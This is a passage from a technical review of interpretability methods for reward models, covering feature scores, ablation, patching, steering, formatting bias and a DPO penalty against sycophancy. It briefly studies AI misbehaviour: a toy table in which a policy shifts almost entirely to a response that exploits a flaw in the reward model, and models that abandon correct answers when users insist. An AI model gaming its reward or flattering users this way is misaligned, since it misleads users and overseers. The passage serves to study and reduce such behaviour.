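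Regressing preference on each feature separately does not control for the other features. Suppose that people care only about formatting, with a weight of 1, and that the formatting feature has a correlation of 0.5 with a feature for practical steps. In a linear version of the model with standardised features, separate regressions would give weights of 1 and 0.5, while a joint regression would give 1 and 0. Movva and colleagues check for this in one important case. On LMArena, people tend to vote against responses that avoid sexual content, and this effect persisted after the researchers controlled for refusals. They say they cannot be sure that any feature causes people's choices, and add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal.

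*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies a similar length-controlled measure to the choices of language models that act as judges. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) instead models people's judgments of particular qualities, using one regression per quality that includes all the response features together. Its weights are therefore closer to a filter and measure something different from those of Movva and colleagues. In its analysis of overall ratings, which compared responses to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the ratings, and the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

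Preferences also vary between groups and individuals. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, annotators on average preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A single weight for the feature would not represent that minority's preference.

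### When training changes the responses

All these scores describe a particular set of responses. A language model in training, the policy, keeps changing that set, and activity scores are useful for predicting the first steps. Under the usual penalty for drift, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number τ is the strength of the penalty. For a small amount of training (large τ), the average activity of feature i on a prompt changes by approximately

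Cov(f_i, r) / τ

The sign of the reward slope within a prompt therefore shows whether the feature will at first become more or less common, something the decoder score alone can't show.

In the earlier example, the feature for invented citations had a decoder score of −1 and a slope of 0. Training with τ = 1 leaves the share of responses with invented citations at exactly 50%. For a prompt where every response contains exactly one citation, real or invented with equal probability, the slope is −1, and the same training reduces the invented share to 27%. The reward model and its decoder scores are the same in both cases.

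More training can even reverse the direction of change. Suppose the policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt, and one feature fires only on those with bullet points.

| Response | Reward | Original share | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, no bullet points | 0 | 60% | 27% | 0.04% |
| Adequate, with bullet points | 1 | 39% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Exploits a flaw in the reward model, no bullet points | 4 | 1% | 25% | 99.5% |

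The feature's slope on the original responses is 0.93, and bullet points become more common at first, then almost disappear as the policy shifts to the exploit. About 60% of samples of 50 original responses would contain no example of the exploit, and a regression on such a sample could not detect it.

*SparseRM* offers some evidence on whether features remain stable when the responses change. Liu and colleagues used their reward model to filter pairs of the policy's own responses, then trained the policy on the remaining pairs. Their reward model was no more accurate on the original test pairs than one that reads the whole activation, but the resulting policies scored 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points higher on the three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to the stability of the features. The gains are small, and random directions might have produced them too, since any reduction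 to 256 numbers limits how closely the reward model can fit its training data.

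## Experiments that intervene on reward models

Researchers intervene on a feature and measure how the reward changes, because correlations between feature activity and reward cannot establish the effect of changing the feature. They may set the feature's activity to zero, add its decoder vector to the reward model's activation, or edit the input text. These interventions can produce different estimates of the same feature's effect because only a text edit passes through the encoder again.

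### Zeroing, steering and editing

In the earlier example, feature 1 fires on all citations, feature 2 fires on invented ones, and the reward is f_1 − f_2. The table shows how three interventions on feature 2 change the reward.

| Intervention | Response with one invented citation | Response with no citations |
|---|---|---|
| Set f_2 to zero | +1 | 0 |
| Add d_2 to the activation | −1 | −1 |
| Delete the invented citation, or insert one | 0 | 0 |

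Zeroing the feature removes its contribution, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Steering has the same effect everywhere, which is why steering with inactive units could still have an effect in the toy models of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). Both results match the decoder score of −1. Editing the text changes both f_1 and f_2, and the changes cancel, so no single decoder score predicts the edit's effect.

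Studies also differ in how they set a feature to zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts f_i d_i from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Other studies encode the activation, set f_i to zero, and replace the activation with the decoder's output, which also discards the reconstruction error ε. At the last layer, subtraction changes the reward by −α_i f_i and replacement changes it by −α_i f_i − w_r·ε. If the feature contributes −0.3 to the reward and the error contributes 0.8, subtraction raises the reward by 0.3 but replacement lowers it by 0.5. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, since both omit the error.

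Zeroing a feature can have a large effect just because it breaks a cancellation between features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined the features that jointly reconstruct the direction in which a language model's activations vary most. These were about 1% of the features in use, but they accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution perpendicular to that direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. This is probably because the perpendicular parts normally cancel across features, so ablating one feature leaves the others' parts uncancelled. In a reward model, such a feature could have a large decoder score and a large ablation effect without representing anything the model rewards or penalizes.

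### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf built a software library, reward-lens, that scores features by w_r·d_i, but tested the approach on larger parts of the model. The two reward models tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 32 layers, and every layer contains a block of attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each model's 64 components add vectors to the running sum that becomes the last activation. Attribution takes the dot product of w_r and the vector a component adds at the last token, just as the decoder score does with a feature's vector.

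Patching measures a component's effect on the reward. The researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output on the other response, and runs the later layers from there. The patching effect is the resulting fall in reward. Nadaf ranked the components separately by the absolute size of their attribution and of their patching effect, using one pair of responses from each of three categories.

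| Rank correlation | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution predicted the patching effects, these correlations would be close to 1. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, with the final one highest), but the MLPs of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09) had the largest patching effects. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in layers 9 to 14 had the largest patching effects. In every category and both models, the final MLP was among the top ten components by attribution for at least 192 of 200 pairs.

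Some disagreement is inevitable because attribution counts only the direct path to the head. Suppose component A writes a vector orthogonal to w_r, and a later component B reads it and writes 6 units along w_r. Attribution assigns 0 to A and 6 to B, although removing either one lowers the reward by 6. Now suppose a third component can supply 4 of the missing units when B is removed, but only if A is present. Removing B then lowers the reward by 2, while removing A still lowers it by 6, so the ranking by effect is the reverse of the ranking by attribution.

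According to Nadaf, the results arise because parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP, whereas nothing later can replace what the early layers provide. This may be true of many components, but it can't explain the near-zero effect of the final MLP, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it and no other component can compensate. If its attribution of 5.60 is the difference between the two responses, swapping its output at the last token should change the reward by about 5.60, apart from the effect of normalisation.

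A likelier explanation is that the patching code copies activations position by position, only over the length that the two responses share. If the preferred response is longer, its last token lies beyond the copied part and keeps its original output. The final MLP processes each token separately and no attention block follows it, so changing its output at earlier tokens cannot affect the reward. The MLP's patching effect would then be exactly zero, however large its contribution.

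The same procedure may exaggerate the effects of early layers. The fall of 30.31 is nearly five times Skywork's average reward gap of 6.4 between the preferred helpfulness response and the other one. If the swap only turned the preferred response into the other, the reward would fall by about 6.4. But once the responses diverge, the fortieth word of one receives the output computed for the fortieth word of the other, which probably scrambles the text. The library includes a patcher that flags activations far from the normal range, but Nadaf used the ordinary patcher for this comparison.

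The sample is also very small. Only the correlation for Skywork's helpfulness pair would remain significant after correcting for six tests, and each p-value applies to the components within one pair, not to responses in general. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, a few extreme components raise the ordinary correlation to +0.42, while the rank correlation is only +0.125. ArmoRM's attributions are also approximate because they use an average of its objectives' directions. The rankings ignore signs, so they can't show whether attribution gets the sign of an effect right.

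The experiment did not test features. Nadaf lists a feature-level study as the next priority, but no published result seems to have followed. The proposed study would test whether a few features have most of the large decoder scores, and measure how many features account for most of the variation in reward on new responses. Neither part requires an intervention, so the study would not show whether ablation effects match decoder scores.

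The experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* could be adapted to test decoder scores against contributions and against chance. The paper studies a probe, a classifier trained on a language model's activations. It ablates 16 features whose decoder vectors align with the probe and compares the result with ablating three other sets of 16: features to which the model's output is sensitive, features chosen by alignment and activity together, and random features. The adapted experiment would use w_r in place of the probe's direction.

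We would learn more from such a test at earlier layers than at the last one, where the algebra already fixes the result apart from normalisation. Nadaf multiplied the activation at each layer by w_r and found that, in Skywork, the gap between two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, on average. Shi and colleagues placed their autoencoder three quarters of the way through another reward model. At that depth in Skywork, most of the preference would not yet be visible along w_r, so decoder scores could miss much of what a feature does.

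### Steering along concept directions

Nadaf obtained much tidier results from steering. For each of six concepts, the library averages the difference in activation between positive and negative examples and scales the result to length 1. It then multiplies this vector by a number between −2 and 2 and adds it to the activation, by default at the last layer. The table gives the results for Skywork. The last column shows the effect of editing the text instead, measured as the average change in reward divided by its standard deviation across pairs.

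| Concept | Cosine with w_r | Reward per unit added | Reward per unit ÷ cosine | Effect of editing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | −5.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −1.13 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | −2.08 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | |

Steering along any vector at the last layer would produce a nearly straight-line response, so the straight line isn't good evidence that the model represents the concept as a linear direction, although Nadaf takes it as a strong sign of this. Adding t units of a unit vector v changes the reward by t(w_r·v), which equals t times the length of w_r times the cosine between w_r and v. The ratio in the fourth column should therefore be the same for every concept, and it varies by less than 5%, which normalisation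 and rounding can explain. The experiment measures the cosine a second time, so it can't confirm that the cosine reflects a real preference. The cosine doesn't determine the effect of patching an early layer in this way, because dozens of nonlinear steps separate that layer from the head.

In ArmoRM, steering changed the reward by less than 0.01 per unit, and the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. This is expected, since the cosines use the same approximate direction. The signs still agreed for all six concepts.

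The text edits gave the opposite sign for all three concepts they covered. Skywork gave lower rewards to longer versions with the same content, to authoritative versions of hedged answers, and to flattering agreement with a false claim. Each result comes from only two or three pairs, so the sizes mean little, but the signs still need explaining. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. Similarly, the verbosity vector may represent the detail in a naturally detailed answer, which padding a text to three or four times its length does not add.

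Steering towards confidence and steering towards hedging both raise the reward, even though the two are opposites. All six directions may therefore share a component that raises reward, for instance because the positive examples tend to be better written or more complete. Steering at the last layer can't separate the effect of a concept from the effect of such a component.

### Suppressing the features for formatting

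Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried to stop reward models from favouring responses for their formatting. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, and an otherwise identical copy of each without the markup. They ran both versions through a reward model and encoded its activations with published autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model the reward models are based on.

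For each feature, Sun and colleagues calculated how much its average activity rose with Markdown and how much this rise varied between pairs. They rescaled both quantities to between 0 and 1, divided the rise by the variation, and selected the ten features with the highest scores. A weak but steady feature with a rise of 0.2 and a variation of 0.01 scores 20, while a strong but erratic one with a rise of 0.8 and a variation of 0.2 scores 4. Because the score depends only on the features' activity, it can select a feature that has no effect on reward or one that lowers the reward of formatted text. Zeroing a feature that lowers this reward would make the bias worse.

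The researchers then set the ten features to zero and replaced the activations with the decoder's output. They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where each question pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

| Average accuracy | Original model | Features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct answer has the better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both answers have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
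| Hard: the incorrect answer has the better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard, which measures the bias, shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points. About 70% of the gap remained, although Sun and colleagues describe the format-based differences as eliminated. Ten features may not cover all formatting, and the answers may differ in other aspects of style. Accuracy on the Normal questions fell by only about a point, so the intervention did little harm to judgments of content.

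Some of the change may come from replacing the activations rather than zeroing the features. In layers 0 to 9, replacing an activation with its unedited reconstruction alone shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, and the main results don't control for this. Random errors would pull every accuracy towards 50%, which fits the falls on Easy and Normal and part of the rise on Hard. But they can't explain why the reward model URM rose from 53.7% to 61.0% on Hard, or why four others rose from near or below 50% to above it. The features therefore probably contribute to the bias, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

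Sun and colleagues intervened only on layers 0 to 9 because the reconstructions were much worse in later layers, which they attribute to the reward model's training. This also makes decoder scores harder to use in practice. The score w_r·d_i is exact at the last layer, but an autoencoder from the base model fits a reward model poorly there. The autoencoder fits well in the early layers, where the score ignores the effects of more than 20 later layers.

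The same features can also have different effects in different reward models. Sun and colleagues took the features they had selected for Skywork and zeroed them in the five other models. In Tulu, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Hard was now higher than Easy, so the model had gone from favouring Markdown to slightly disfavouring it. In Base-RM, Hard rose by only 1.3 points while Easy fell by 13.1. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors were identical in every case, so these differences must come from the reward models.

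For comparison, the researchers also averaged the difference in activation between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracted this vector at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that removing the bias requires splitting activations into sparse features. The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it subtracts the vector from every response, with or without Markdown, whereas zeroing a feature affects only activations where the feature fires. In a linear model, subtracting the same vector from both responses would not change the preference between them. Removing each activation's component along the vector would be a fairer test.

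The method also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the incorrect answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing features chosen in the same way raised it to 66.0%.

### Features that respond to rewording

Text edits can also help find features by showing which ones respond. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* compared texts that differed in a single word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful", and measured how much the feature activities changed. The paper studied language models trained on feedback, not reward models.

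*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies edits to four reward models. In one type of edit, GPT-4o rewords both responses at the places where the reward is most sensitive, until the model's preference flips. Another type adds to the better response a warning that the text may be harmful or misleading, and also adds a sentence calling the worse response helpful and safe. The researchers rank each feature by how much its average activity rises after the edit. They then multiply the activities of the top features in layer 12 by zero or a negative number.

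This ranking doesn't distinguish features that raise reward from those that lower it. After the second type of edit, features for warnings and features for reassurance should both become more active, though they probably have opposite effects on reward. Setting both to zero would still help, because one wrongly lowers the better response's reward and the other wrongly raises the worse response's reward. So the method's success wouldn't show whether any particular feature raises or lowers reward.

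The results for a Skywork model on safety comparisons show the drawbacks of the edit. The test included only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

| Skywork (Llama), safety pairs | Reworded pairs corrected | Pairs with added sentences corrected | Unedited pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
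| Suppressing features | 29.5% | 25.2% | 84–86% | about 81% |
| Learned correction | 20.5% | 81.3% | 94–96% | 86–87% |

The learned correction adds a weighted sum of all the normalised feature activities to the reward, without changing the activations. The researchers fit the weights so that the reward model ranks edited pairs correctly and its results on unedited pairs hardly change. Across the four models, two datasets and two types of edit, the learned correction fixed more pairs than suppression did in 13 of 16 comparisons.

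One interpretation is that the features that respond to an edit are often not the ones that affect the reward. But the learned correction also has far more freedom, since it can give every feature its own weight. Suppression may also look more effective than it is, because the test includes only pairs that the edit had flipped. Many of these may have nearly equal rewards, so almost any disturbance would flip some of them back. Such a disturbance would also cause some unedited pairs to be ranked incorrectly, as suppression did. Suppressing an equal number of random features would show how much of the recovery comes from the choice of features.

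### Penalising reliance on agreement

Fel and colleagues intervened during training instead of afterwards. They trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses but no separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities take the place of the reward. If π is the model in training and π_0 the model before it, the preference margin between a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r is proportional to

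log[π(y_c)/π_0(y_c)] − log[π(y_r)/π_0(y_r)]

This margin corresponds to the difference r_c − r_r in the Bradley–Terry model. The results therefore concern a preference score inside a language model and may not carry over to a reward model with a linear head.

The unwanted concept was sycophancy, measured by how often the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user insists that the answer is wrong. DPO raised this rate in OLMo 3, even though a language-model judge classed fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic. Those examples were more often rejected responses than chosen ones. Removing examples that resembled sycophancy helped only slightly.

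The researchers estimated a direction v for sycophancy from the model before DPO. They took the difference between its average activations on replies that give in and on replies that hold firm, so v is a pattern in the brain-imaging sense. One version used scripted pairs of replies to the same question, with phrases such as an apology or a statement of disagreement. Another used 4,706 of the model's own conversations, sorted by whether the model had abandoned a correct answer. Steering with the scripted version could move the sycophancy rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%.

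During DPO, they added a penalty to the loss:

λ E[((∇s·v)(h·v))²]

Here s is the preference margin as a function of the activation h, and λ sets the strength. ∇s·v measures how fast the margin changes along v, so it serves as the decoder score. h·v measures how far the activation extends along v, so the product of the two resembles a contribution. If ∇s·v is 0.5 and h·v is 2, the product is 1, and with λ = 0.3 that example adds 0.3 to the loss.

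With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the gains from DPO on six benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO. The penalty also worked for models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, at similar values of λ. Filtering the data, penalising sycophantic examples and adding a prompt about sycophancy during training each reduced sycophancy but lost a comparable share of the gains, much as lowering the learning rate did.

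These results show that a direction estimated from averages can control how preference training changes a model. They are weaker evidence that the model had stopped relying on the concept. For a linear readout, all the measures of reliance are zero together, yet penalties based on some of the other measures failed. Fel and colleagues suspect that those penalties need examples in which the behaviour is visible, whereas the product changes the direction of the training updates more strongly.

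An experiment on bird photographs compared patterns with filters as the direction to penalise, which the sycophancy experiment didn't do. The background perfectly predicted the type of bird in the training images, and the researchers penalised reliance on the background while keeping the network's activations fixed. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was about 90% when the direction was a pattern (the difference between averages) and about 80% when it was a filter (the weights of a logistic classifier).

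Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalised model into a model trained with ordinary DPO to estimate where sycophancy was reduced. Copying five consecutive layers around layer 17, where the penalty was applied, reproduced up to 76% of the reduction, while copying individual layers after layer 17 reproduced none. The penalty therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing what the earlier layers write into the activation, not how the later layers use it.
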